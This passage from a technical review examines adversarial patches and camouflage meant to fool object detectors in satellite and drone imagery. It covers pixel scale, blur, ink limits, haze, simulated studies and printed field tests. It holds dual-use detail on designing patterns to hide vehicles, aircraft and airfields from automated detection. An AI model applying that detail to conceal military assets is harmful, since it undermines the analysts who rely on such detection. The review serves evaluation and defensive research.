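Even the count of 11 pixels in the last row is generous. If the car is parked exactly in line with the pixel grid, usually only six pixels lie wholly on the patch, and the others mix it with the bare roof. The strips that Du and colleagues laid around a car are each 3.2 m long but only 20 cm wide, so at 30 cm per pixel, at least a third of every pixel along a strip is ordinary ground.

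The relevant resolution is that of the detector's input. Woo and Lee shrink each image to 256 × 256 pixels before running the detector, so even a sharp photograph may lose the pattern's detail at that step.

Hartnett and colleagues calculate in the other direction, from pixels to ground size. They designed a patch 160 pixels wide for xView, a satellite image dataset with 30 cm pixels. On the ground, that patch would be 48 m wide and cover 2,304 square metres. They printed it on a sheet 4 feet (1.2 m) wide, about 40 times smaller in each direction. The sheet would be only about 4 pixels wide in a satellite image at that resolution. They suspect their printed patches failed mainly because of scale, since even shrinking a digital patch by a tenth could make it useless.

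### Blur, colour and tilt

In a real camera, each pixel also receives light from the squares of ground neighbouring its own, which the calculation so far has left out. Engineers describe the resulting blur with the modulation transfer function, which gives the share of a striped pattern's contrast that survives at each stripe width. *The Benefits of Very Low Earth Orbit for Earth Observation Missions* (2020) explains that each source of blur has its own function, with values between 0 and 1, and that multiplying these functions gives their combined effect.

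*On the validation of pansharpening methods* (2021) lists a modulation transfer function value of 0.14 for the WorldView-3 satellite's panchromatic band at the sampling limit, where the stripes are one pixel wide. Stripes that differ by the full 255 levels on the ground would therefore differ by about 36 in the image. If the function has the Gaussian shape common in pansharpening software, stripes two pixels wide keep about 61 per cent of their contrast. An attacker who wants a clear pattern at 30 cm per pixel would thus have to paint blocks about 60 cm wide, and an A0 sheet has room for two of them.

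The satellite measures colour even more coarsely. *System Characterization Report on the WorldView-3 Imager* (Cantrell, Christopherson and colleagues, 2021), a US Geological Survey report, gives the pixel size as 31 cm in the panchromatic band but 1.24 m in the colour bands. One colour pixel therefore covers 1.54 square metres, more than the 1.0 square metre of the whole roof patch. Pansharpening can make the picture look as if it had colour at 31 cm, but the satellite measured roughly one colour for the entire patch, mixed with the colour of the car, so the attacker is left with about a dozen shades of grey and one tint.

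Cantrell and colleagues also measured the blur in delivered images. In the blue, green and red bands, about 18 per cent of the contrast remained at the sampling limit, roughly half of what the pansharpening paper lists for the same bands. Processing between the sensor and the finished product may account for some of the difference. An attacker who relied on the higher figures would overestimate how much of the pattern reaches the detector.

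Each pixel also covers more ground as the camera tilts. *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) includes 27 pictures of Atlanta that the WorldView-2 satellite took during five minutes of a single pass. Each pixel covered 46 cm across at 7.8 degrees from vertical and 1.67 m at 54 degrees. The A0 patch would have covered almost five pixels at the smaller angle and about a third of a pixel at the larger one.

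Detectors also perform worse on views far from vertical. The best network that Weir and colleagues tested for outlining buildings had an F1 score of 0.62 (out of 1) on views within 25 degrees of vertical and 0.22 beyond 40 degrees. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) suggests that an attacker may have little reason to prepare for extreme angles, since such images are hard to analyse anyway. That is reasonable for routine monitoring, but in an emergency analysts use whatever images are available. The first clear high-resolution image of San Juan that the public saw after Hurricane Maria was taken at 51.9 degrees from vertical.

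### Ink, haze and sunlight

A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The non-printability score in the loss function of Du and colleagues measures the gap:

$$NPS(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \|p_{u,v} - c\|_2$$

The computer measures the distance from each cell's colour $p_{u,v}$ to the nearest colour $c$ in a list $C$ of printable colours, then adds up the distances. The list is usually generic, but Shrestha and colleagues made theirs by printing a chart of 216 colours on their own printer, scanning it and measuring the result. The average chroma, or colourfulness, had fallen from 60.1 to 32.7.

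Limiting a pattern to the duller colours that can be printed changes which models are vulnerable, but defenders cannot rely on it for protection. Shrestha and colleagues tested this in simulation with two designs that differed only in their available colours. One used evenly spaced screen colours and the other used the measured inks. They optimised each design three times. The printable design was clearly stronger against three of six networks that label every pixel with one of a fixed set of classes, by up to 12 percentage points. It was clearly weaker against two of four object detectors, by 1 to 2 points.

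Haze lowers contrast more predictably. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), which tests an attack limited to realistic-looking cloud and haze, models uniform haze as

$$H(x) = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta C$$

where $x$ is the clear picture, $C$ the colour of the haze and $\beta$ its strength. If two parts of a pattern differ by $d$, they differ by $(1-\beta)d$ after the haze. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the one-pixel stripes that blur had already cut from 255 levels to 36 would fall to 25. Software can stretch the contrast afterwards, but this amplifies the sensor's noise by the same factor.

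The sun's height affects both how brightly a ground pattern is lit and how much of it is in shadow. A flat surface receives direct sunlight in proportion to the sine of the sun's elevation. At 50 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Kyiv, the noon sun stands about 63 degrees high in midsummer and 17 in midwinter, so a flat roof gets about a third as much direct light in winter. The operator can correct for uniform dimming by changing the exposure, but shadows are harder to correct for. A wall 6 m high casts a 3 m shadow at noon in midsummer and a 20 m one in midwinter, which could shade half of a ground pattern.

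The evidence that adding weather to the optimisation helps is mixed. Du and colleagues pasted roof patches into pictures of a street and added simulated weather. Patches optimised without weather lowered the detector's scores by 61.5 per cent on average, compared with 55.8 per cent for those optimised with it. Woo and Lee ran a similar comparison and also concluded that weather does not help. However, the patches optimised with weather reduced mAP further in all six of their comparisons, so the answer depends on the measure.

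### Not knowing when or from where

An attacker can learn much about a satellite in advance. WorldView-3 crosses the equator at about 10:30 in the morning, local time, on each daylit pass, and can view a given place from within 20 degrees of vertical about every five days, according to Cantrell and colleagues. This narrows down the sun's position, but the attacker cannot tell from it whether the operator will point the camera at the site on a particular pass, which other satellites will image it, or whether it will have snowed.

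Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this ignorance weakens an attack, using 24 simulated near-vertical views in which a network had correctly located a vehicle. When they optimised a separate printable patch for each view, the network missed the vehicle every time. A single printable patch designed to work on every vehicle and view made the network miss the vehicle in 10 of the 24. Removing the printing limits raised that to 14, so having to work on every vehicle and view weakened the attack more than the printing limits did. The single-view results are a best case for the attacker, since they tested each patch on the same picture they had used to design it.

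Czaja and colleagues looked at changes over time, using 66 sites with at least eight satellite pictures each, taken on different dates. They pasted a square patch 30, 40 or 50 m wide into the middle of every picture to try to make a scene classifier report a label of the attacker's choice, such as "hospital".

| Patch width | Success, designed on one picture | Success, designed on four pictures |
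|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% |

Designing the pattern on pictures from more dates helped much more than adding 20 m of width. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the success rates appear to include the design pictures, and four of those raise the average more than one does. Czaja and colleagues also kept only pictures with the sun at least 60 degrees high, a viewing angle under 30 degrees and little cloud. At Kyiv's latitude, the noon sun gets that high for only about two months a year, so an attacker there would face far more variation than the experiment included.

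### Two sets of changes that barely overlap

These limits describe the changes that a ground attacker can make to an image. Mei and colleagues specify a patch with a mask $M$, a grid that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is then

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern $p$ may take any value inside the mask, whereas a norm-bounded attack can reach every pixel but change each one only slightly.

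The table uses a colour image 512 pixels square, which has 262,144 pixels and 786,432 colour values, each from 0 to 1. It compares the largest change allowed by an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 with the largest change an A0 roof patch could make. The comparison rounds the patch to whole pixels and ignores losses from blur, ink and haze. Energy means the sum of the squared changes.

| | Every value moves by 8/255 | Roof patch at 5.6 cm | Roof patch at 30 cm |
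|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 262,144 | 315 | 12 |
| Largest change to one value | 8 levels | 255 levels | 255 levels |
| Energy | 774 | 945 | 36 |
| Straight-line distance ($L_2$) | 27.8 | 30.7 | 6.0 |
| Sum of all changes | 24,672 | 945 | 36 |

At 5.6 cm, the two attacks have similar energy, but neither could produce the other's changes. The patch changes individual pixel values by up to 32 times the norm limit, while the norm-bounded attack changes more than 260,000 pixels that the patch cannot reach. The only patterns both could produce are very faint, within 8 levels of the bare roof's colour, and blur and haze would mostly remove them. At 30 cm, the attacks also differ in energy.

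The last row of the table helps explain why small changes everywhere are so effective. When changes are small, their effect on a detector's score is roughly the sum of the change to each value in the image times the score's sensitivity to that value. If the sensitivity were equal everywhere, the norm-bounded attack would have 26 times the effect of the patch at 5.6 cm and 685 times its effect at 30 cm. In a real detector, the score for a car depends mainly on pixels near the car, and large changes do not simply add up, so the real ratios will be smaller. Still, a patch needs strong effects in one place because it cannot add up tiny effects across the whole image as a norm-bounded attack does.

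A proof that a detector finds a car under every change of up to 8/255 to each pixel does not cover larger changes, such as twelve pixels going from black to white. A proof that covers every possible patch on the roof still leaves out faint changes to the surrounding road.

A norm limit large enough to contain the patch would cover both, but it is useless for training because it also allows changes that remove the car. An $L_2$ limit of 31 would contain every possible roof patch at 5.6 cm. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 2,600 pixels at that resolution, and if each of its colour values differs from the asphalt by 0.3, painting it out is a change of only about 26. At 30 cm, the patch needs a limit of 6.0, and painting out the car is a change of only 4.9.

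Sensors other than cameras have the same problem. *SAIPAS* (2025) notes that limiting a perturbation's norm does not guarantee that the altered image obeys the physics of radar imaging.

### Surfaces big enough for a satellite

Czaja and colleagues expect a practical attacker to alter a few regions of modest size. An A0 sheet covers 21 by 15 pixels at 5.6 cm per pixel. To cover the same number of pixels in satellite imagery at 30 cm per pixel, a pattern would need to be about 6.4 by 4.5 m. That is too big for a car roof, but many other surfaces are large enough. The dimensions below are typical examples.

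| Surface | Size | Pixels at 30 cm | Pixels at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a car roof | 1.2 × 0.8 m | 4 × 3 | less than 1 |
| Net over a vehicle | 12 × 12 m | 40 × 40 | 4 × 4 |
| Frigate | 130 × 15 m | 433 × 50 | 43 × 5 |
| Warehouse roof | 100 × 50 m | 333 × 167 | 33 × 17 |
| Runway | 3,000 × 45 m | 10,000 × 150 | 1,000 × 15 |

No single pixel count determines whether a patch can mislead a detector. At 30 cm per pixel a car is only 15 by 6 pixels, but a roof patch covers the same share of it as at any other resolution, so a detector that can recognise a car from 90 pixels might be misled by a 12-pixel patch. Networks can evidently recognise objects from very few pixels. Weir and colleagues found that coarsening their training images to 1.67 m per pixel lowered their best network's score on near-vertical views only from 0.62 to 0.59. At that resolution, most of the buildings in those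 images would cover fewer than about 60 pixels.

Even so, more pixels seem to help the attacker. Czaja and colleagues found that their patches worked more often when they covered more pixels of the classifier's input. Stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks were among the hardest scenes to disguise, probably because shrinking these large sites to the classifier's input size left few pixels for the patch. Shrestha and colleagues found in simulation that attacks succeeded much less often at higher altitudes.

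An optimised pattern may not be worthwhile even when it covers enough pixels. A 12 m net can simply cover the vehicle, and a hangar hides an aircraft whatever colour its roof is. A pattern is more useful for objects too large to cover, such as ships, or for the open ground around parked aircraft. A frigate's deck has plenty of pixels, but masts, guns and a landing pad break it up, and the ship's heading changes from one picture to the next. An airfield apron is flat and does not move. Its owner could also order commercial satellite pictures of it, run a detector on them, and repaint any parts of the pattern that had not shown up.

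## Simulated ground attacks: pasted patches and rendered scenes

Most researchers who test whether a ground pattern can fool a detector do so in simulation, which requires no printing or flying. They usually design the pattern by expectation over transformation, inserting it into many images at the size it would have on the ground. They then freeze the pattern, insert it into images not used in the design, and count the objects the detector misses.

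Some studies paste the pattern into real photographs, so the background and vehicles are real, but the pattern has no glare or shadow of its own. Others render the whole scene in three dimensions. Light and perspective then affect the pattern as they affect the vehicle, and the researchers know exactly where the camera is, but everything in the picture is artificial.

Simulation also lets researchers compare many attacks under identical conditions. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 simulated runs, far more than a team could fly with a drone in the same light.

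### Early studies with pasted patches

Czaja and colleagues built physical limits into their attack on satellite images. They designed each patch in metres, as a flat opaque square made of half-metre cells, and used the ground sample distance recorded with every image to paste it at the right size. The attacker had to use one patch for all the satellite's passes over a site and could not adjust it between passes. The images of a site did not line up exactly, so the patch also landed in a slightly different place each time. One patch made the classifier mistake a helipad for an office building in one image but had no effect in a second, very similar image.

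Their 50 m patches, designed on four images of a site, produced the attacker's chosen label in 53.1 per cent of images and any wrong label in 67.3 per cent. The study had no unoptimised patch for comparison. A blank 50 m square in the middle of the image can hide the building that the label describes, so covering the building probably accounts for some of the 67.3 per cent. The 53.1 per cent figure is better evidence that the pattern works, because a blank square would rarely cause a place of worship to be labelled as a hospital.

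In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) moved from labelling scenes to hiding objects, testing whether a patch could conceal a large military asset, such as an aircraft, that is hard to cover with a net. They optimised patches against YOLOv2, a 2016 detector, on 2,200 satellite and aerial images from the DOTA collection, and tested them on another 850. Parked aircraft can face any direction, so they rotated the patch through 360 degrees during design, and most of the finished patterns consist of rings.

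They also pasted in random-noise patches of the same size as a control. The table shows average precision. They treated the detector's own results on the untouched images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100 by definition. Patch width is relative to the box around the aircraft.

| Layout | Patch width | Random noise | Optimised patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.6 | 5.6 | 47.0 |
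| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0 | 37.8 | 56.2 |
| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 7.5% each | 95.4 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| Small, muted colours | 10% | 94.3 | 77.4 | 16.9 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0 | 83.3 | 15.7 |

Random noise the size of the large patch cut the detector's score by nearly half, so the large patch's apparent lead overstates the effect of its pattern. The pattern itself had more effect in the small patch, which covers just 1 per cent of the box. An air force could make the small patch, which would be about 3 m wide on an aircraft 30 m long, or 10 pixels at 30 cm per pixel.

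Adhikari and colleagues tested such patches on only one detector, which they knew completely, and never printed a patch. This is limited evidence for their claim that the patches are a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. They expected a printed version to work because other printed patches had already hidden people from cameras at close range.

### Looking for the patch

An adversarial patch is usually bright and busy, so a defender could look for the patch itself without identifying what lies under it. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten patches from earlier studies, including the one by Adhikari and colleagues, onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector achieved an F1 score of 0.999.

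Van Etten then tried to make patches that were harder to spot. The 24 new patches covered between 12 and 30 per cent of each bus, car, truck or van in a set of drone photographs, and most were partly transparent. They lowered the vehicle detector's mean F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of them found the 24 with a mean F1 of 0.68, so a patched vehicle was easier to find than an unpatched one. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to spot. The study had no control patch, so some of the drop in the vehicle detector's F1 may have come from merely covering part of the vehicle.

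The patch detector missed two black-and-white patches, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, while the vehicle detector's score fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the coloured patches in the training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names, and the patch detector scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on four other grey patches that were not in its training set.

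An attacker who expects a patch detector can design a patch to evade it. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) reports that a patch optimised to fool both the object detector and a patch detector worked about as well as one optimised to fool only the object detector. A patch detector is easy to add and should catch careless attackers, but it is much less reliable against someone who knows it is there.

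### Camouflage that someone could paint

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, tested how much less effective an attack becomes when someone must be able to make it with ordinary tools. They rendered cars on aerial backgrounds at 12.5 cm per pixel and optimised a single pattern covering the whole car. They then required the pattern to consist of squares about 15 cm wide (which someone could apply as stickers), to leave the windows and certain other parts bare so that the car could still be driven, or to use only five preset colours.

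They optimised the patterns in PyTorch3D, a simple renderer, and tested them again in Blender, which models light more realistically. To calculate the success rate, they took the number of cars the detectors stopped detecting because of the change, subtracted the number newly detected, and divided the result by the number detected before the change.

| Change to the car | Simple renderer | Realistic renderer |
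|---|---|---|
| Pattern without limits | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| 15 cm squares | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Windows bare | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| 15 cm squares, five preset colours, windows bare | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random pattern in 15 cm squares, five preset colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| New body shape, ordinary paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |

Using 15 cm squares barely weakened the attack in the simple renderer, as expected, because finer detail would have been lost at 12.5 cm per pixel anyway. Leaving the windows bare weakened it by 20 points or more. Changing the car's shape worked well without any paint, but the bodywork had to bulge outward by up to 40 per cent of the car's width, which Yeghiazaryan and colleagues rate as impractical.

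The cheapest camouflage succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time in the simple renderer and 44.6 per cent in Blender, so anyone who had used only the simple renderer would have dismissed it. But the random pattern also did much better in Blender, where it succeeded nearly half as often as the camouflage. The detectors had trained on images from the simple renderer and were less accurate on Blender's, so they may have been closer to missing the cars even without camouflage. On real photographs their average precision was only 49 to 64 per cent, compared with 80 to 96 per cent for the same designs trained on real images. Success rates against such weak detectors probably overstate the danger to a good one.

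### A decal within five sets of limits

Shrestha and colleagues ran the most careful simulation so far. They rendered 12,562 images of ten vehicles in an artificial city, from altitudes of 20 to 60 m and nadir angles of 0 to 70 degrees. They used seven of the vehicles to design their decals and tested them on 2,534 views of the other three, a box truck and two pickups. The main decals are 2.0 m square and lie on a flat panel on top of the vehicle.

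They defined five nested sets of limits, each of which keeps the limits before it and adds another.

| Level | Limit added |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: every colour value is free |
| 1 | Blur that removes detail too fine for the camera |
| 2 | A penalty for colour changes, except along the edges of an existing design |
| 3 | A fixed set of ink colours |
| 4 | Colours close to those of the existing design, a cargo marking |

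For a smaller decal, 1.2 m wide, going from level 0 to level 4 cut the number of values the computer could adjust from 196,608 to 378. Success against SegFormer-B0, a network that labels every pixel of an image, fell from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent. The study compares only the two ends of the scale, so it doesn't show which limit reduced success the most.

Limiting the inks to the printer's duller colours, rather than evenly spaced screen colours, made the attack more successful against some networks and less successful against others. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that dull colours might suit patterns that the camera will blur, so they made eleven more decals to check. Neither the strength of the colours nor their number explained the result. Decals made with three random sets of eight inks, matched to the printer's in number, lightness and strength, succeeded 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent of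 the time. The particular hues evidently matter, but nobody yet knows why, so a defender cannot work out from a printer's specifications how dangerous its decals would be.

### What any object on the roof would do

Shrestha and colleagues tested the 2.0 m decals on eleven models: six segmentation networks, which label every pixel from a fixed list of classes; four object detectors; and CLIPSeg, which marks whatever a text prompt describes. They ran CLIPSeg with three prompts, for a total of 13 test conditions. The attacker had full knowledge of SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, and the decals had to transfer to the other models.

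They counted only vehicles that the model had located in the clean picture, and calculated net success by subtracting the success rate of a control of the same size. The paper's abstract describes the controls as optimised, but its methods section defines them as the cargo marking before any optimisation. The table gives percentages from one run with the printer's colours. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

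| Model | Decal | Control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 76.8 | 17.3 | 59.6 |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 19.3 | 1.2 | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 12.7 | 0.1 | 12.7 |
| Three other segmentation networks | 1.7 to 5.8 | 0.0 to 1.0 | 1.7 to 4.8 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 43.3 | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 42.1 | 37.0 | 5.1 |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
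| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| FCOS (detector) | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

CLIPSeg located no vehicles even in clean pictures when given its third prompt, "a vehicle seen from above", so there was nothing to attack. The large figure for DeepLabv3 should also be read with caution, because that network found only 27 per cent of the vehicles before any attack.

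After subtracting the control's effect, no detector lost more than 2.6 percentage points, whatever the decal's colours. Between about a third and nine-tenths of the raw success against detectors would have come from any object of that size on the vehicle. In the successful cases that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, RetinaNet's score for the vehicle fell only to between 0.42 and 0.49, and the detection threshold was 0.5. A defender using a slightly lower threshold would still have detected those vehicles.

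Even with a size-matched control, the result depends on what the object looks like. The cargo marking fooled SegFormer-B0 in 0.1 per cent of cases, but a plain grey square of the same size did so in 8.2 per cent. The decal's advantage is therefore nearly 13 percentage points over the cargo marking but 4.5 over the grey square. Adding almost anything to the box truck's bare roof helped the network, and a grey square improved its outline of the truck in 96 per cent of cases.

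*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) uses a plain white patch as its baseline. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tests published camouflage patterns and a random pattern on a rendered car. In the night scene, the random pattern hid the car from the DETR detector as completely as the best optimised patterns did, but it had no effect at noon. Ideally, a study should report several controls under every condition, because any single control can make the attack look more effective than it is.

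The decal affected the detector less than the small patch of Adhikari and colleagues, which cut average precision by 56 points more than noise did. Different constraints may explain the gap. Their patch had to fool only one detector, which they knew completely, and could use any pattern that lowered its scores. The decal had to work on both a segmentation network and a detector, with 1,386 adjustable values and colours close to those of a cargo marking. A printable decal designed for a single detector might do better, but these results don't test that.

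An attack can also fail because its optimisation went wrong. The first full-knowledge attack on one segmentation network, UPerNet-Swin-T, succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, about the same as its control, which made the network look immune. After Shrestha and colleagues found and fixed a problem in the optimisation, the attack succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time.

### Altitude, angle and movement

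The next table shows how the printer-colour decal did against SegFormer-B0 in near-vertical views. The camera's focal length gives the width of the decal in pixels.

| Altitude | Ground sample distance | Decal width in pixels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 2.7 to 4.2 cm | 47 to 75 | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 4.2 to 5.6 cm | 36 to 47 | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 5.6 to 7.0 cm | 28 to 36 | 6.7% |
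| 50 to 63 m | 7.0 to 8.9 cm | 23 to 28 | 3.6% |

An attack counted as successful here if the network's outline of the vehicle overlapped the true one by less than half. Even after a successful attack, an analyst would often still see part of the vehicle marked.

The decal covers the same share of the vehicle at every altitude, so the loss of pixels probably explains the decline. Even at 63 m, the decal spans more than three times as many pixels as it would in a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel. A larger pattern, or one designed for greater heights, might lose less of its effect. Each row is based on only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles.

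Tests on real photographs gave similar results. *EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pasted a single patch onto every vehicle roof in 6,284 drone pictures taken from 50, 70 and 90 m. It tried three ways of designing the patch against three detectors, and none produced an attack that was reliable at all heights.

The decal also worked less often when the camera was tilted. Its success rate fell from 28.9 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to 17.2 per cent at 20 to 30 degrees and 4.0 per cent at 40 to 50 degrees. It never worked in 80 views beyond 60 degrees. Distance partly explains the decline, since a camera at a fixed altitude is twice as far from the vehicle at 60 degrees as at zero. Shrestha and colleagues also designed the decal using only views within 8 degrees of vertical, so an attacker who prepared for tilted cameras could probably do better. The four detectors showed no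 clear trend with angle, because the decal barely affected them at any angle.

A moving camera gives the defender many views of the same object. Phute and colleagues optimised patterns for ten kinds of street object in rendered scenes, under various combinations of weather, camera movement and detector. The attack succeeded in 78 per cent of the combinations against a fixed, raised camera and in 20 per cent against a camera flying over. These were not overhead images of vehicles, but an attacker faces the same problem with a drone that films its target, though not with a satellite that takes a single frame.

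### Fitting one image or all of them

Shrestha and colleagues' comparison of universal patches with patches fitted to a single view also shows how much of the vehicle outside the patch disappears from a network's map. All the patches were 2.0 m wide and had the same objective and the same position on the vehicle. The 24 test views showed the two pickups. The table gives the share of all the vehicle's pixels that disappeared from SegFormer-B0's map.

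| Patch | Lost under the patch | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, any colours | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One per view, printable | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One per view, any colours | 48.4% | 47.0% |

The right-hand column is more informative, because any opaque object can remove the pixels it covers. The vehicle's uncovered pixels look the same as before, so the network misses them only because of the patch's pattern. A patch fitted to one view and free to use any colour removed 47 per cent of the vehicle in this way, and about 95 per cent in total. The universal patches removed 3 to 6.5 per cent in this way, so they mostly affected the pixels they covered.

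When Shrestha and colleagues scored a universal patch on its own training pictures, it removed only 3.3 per cent of vehicle pixels outside its edges, so a failure to carry over to unfamiliar vehicles cannot alone explain the universal patches' weak results. The difficulty is that a universal patch has to work on many pictures, and a colour arrangement that exploits the shadows and background of one picture can be useless or even harmful in the next.

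Unlike an attacker on the ground, someone who edits stored images can change any pixel and can compute the change after seeing the image. Both attackers are limited to the same 2 m square, so the experiment measures only the second advantage, which increases the number of vehicle pixels lost outside the square by a factor of seven to nine. An intruder who could also alter the road around the vehicle would be at least as powerful.

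Many ground attackers know what they are protecting, though, so they fall somewhere between the rows of the table. The owner of six bombers on one apron needs a pattern that works only on those six, from any direction and in any light in which the satellite sees them. The patches of Czaja and colleagues come closest to this case, because each was fitted to one site across several dates. Shrestha and colleagues did not try a patch for one vehicle under many views, so their 3 to 6.5 per cent may be too low for such an owner, while the best case of 47 per cent is certainly too high.

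A patch study can overstate the threat from the ground even if its patches look like physical objects. If the researchers optimise a new patch for each test image, they are simulating an intruder who edits the image files but changes only a small square of each. A detector that withstands such patches should also withstand universal ones drawn from the same set of patterns, but one that fails may still be safe from anything that someone could lay out before the satellite passes.

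### What the simulations leave out

A simulation includes only the difficulties its makers put in. Shrestha and colleagues' rendered city has clear weather, three fixed times of day and a camera that never moves, so it has no haze or motion blur. They fine-tuned most of their models on images from the same city, and those models may react differently to real images. Pasted patches usually stay flat and clean, but a sheet on a real aircraft would have to fit around engines and antennas, and it would wrinkle, fade and collect dirt.

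How the pattern is added to the image can also bias the result. Phute and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which researchers render a vehicle with a plain green area, then paste the pattern over it. If the software misjudges the corners by a couple of pixels, the pattern changes from one frame to the next, unlike a printed sheet. They conclude that this makes attacks look stronger than they are. A pasted pattern may also be sharper than the vehicle around it. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues had to blur their rendered cars, and detectors trained on images with too little or too much blur did worse on real photographs.

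None of these simulations includes the whole chain from sensor to detector, with its compression, pansharpening and tiling. They also cannot show whether anyone would notice people unrolling a large printed sheet on an airfield.

A simulated success rate is a poor estimate of the real one because some of these omissions make an attack look too strong, while a poor search makes it look too weak. Comparisons within one simulation, such as those between altitudes or between universal and fitted patches, are safer because the same errors affect both sides. Even so, a ranking can change when the patches are printed. Woo and Lee found that strips around a car worked best when pasted into images, but a patch on the roof worked best when printed.

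## Field tests with printed patches

At least two research groups have put printed patches on full-size vehicles outdoors and filmed them from above, with opposite results. Du and colleagues tested eleven combinations of car, patch and conditions, and the detector's confidence fell in all of them. Hartnett and colleagues searched their footage and found no frame in which a patch had worked. Other groups have used toy cars and model aircraft, which are cheaper to film but leave out much of what makes the real attack difficult.

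### Three cars, seen from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 m. They had photographed both sites beforehand and designed separate patterns for each, using 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park. Someone who wanted to hide cars in a known place could prepare the same way.

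They printed the patterns on coated paper and tested them on three cars under their control. They filmed the cars with and without patches, ran the detector on the frames, and divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the score fell by three-quarters.

| Site and car | Roof patch, sun | Roof patch, shade | Roof patch, moving car | Strips around the car, sun |
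|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| Street, white | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Car park, grey | 0.509 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, white | 0.746 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue | not tested | 0.208 | not tested | not tested |

In the illustrated examples, cars without patches scored above 0.9. A car that starts at 0.9 drops below the detection threshold of 0.5 when the ratio is under about 0.56, and nine of the eleven ratios are that low. The other two are for the white car, whose average score would have stayed near 0.67, so the detector would usually still have found it. The blue car scored lower than the others even without a patch, which made it easier to push below the threshold.

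The 7,351 frames amount to only about five minutes of video at 25 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the real sample is three cars at two sites. The results vary a lot even within this sample. The white car, parked in the sun with a patch on its roof, had a ratio of 0.285 in the street and 0.746 in the car park. The camera was higher in the car park, but the camera model, the pattern and the background also differed, so height may not be the reason for the difference.

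A bigger weakness is that Du and colleagues never printed a control patch. They tested random patterns of the same size only by pasting them digitally into images. The next table compares the average drop in score for pasted patches with the drops measured for printed ones.

| Site and patch | Random pattern, pasted | Optimised pattern, pasted | Optimised pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66 to 80% |
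| Street, strips around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

In the street, the printed roof patches did about as well as the pasted ones and far better than a pasted random pattern. This is the study's best evidence that an optimised pattern can still work after being printed and filmed. The car park results are much less convincing. The three printed patches there lowered the score by 51 per cent on average, the same as a pasted random pattern. This compares printed patches with a pasted one, so it doesn't prove that the optimised pattern was useless, but testing a printed random pattern on the same three roofs would have been an easy way to find out.

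The strips around the car lost about half their effect when printed and became less effective than the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint can alter, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. That is plausible, since people placing strips on a street make errors that software avoids when pasting them into an image. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by shifting the printed strips a few centimetres at a time.

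### One field test in two papers

Woo and Lee report the same field test as Du and colleagues, so their paper adds no further evidence for these results. Their table of physical results contains the same eleven ratios to three decimal places, and its caption cites Du and colleagues. Their totals of 5,225 frames for the street and 2,126 for the car park equal the sums of the patched and unpatched frames in the earlier study. Yet they describe the printing and filming as part of their own experiment.

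Shrestha and colleagues have already made the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. They cite two papers, one by Woo and Lee and one by Hartnett and colleagues, as independent evidence that printed patches do worse than pasted ones. But the printed evidence in Woo and Lee comes from Du and colleagues, who regard it as a demonstration that the attack works.

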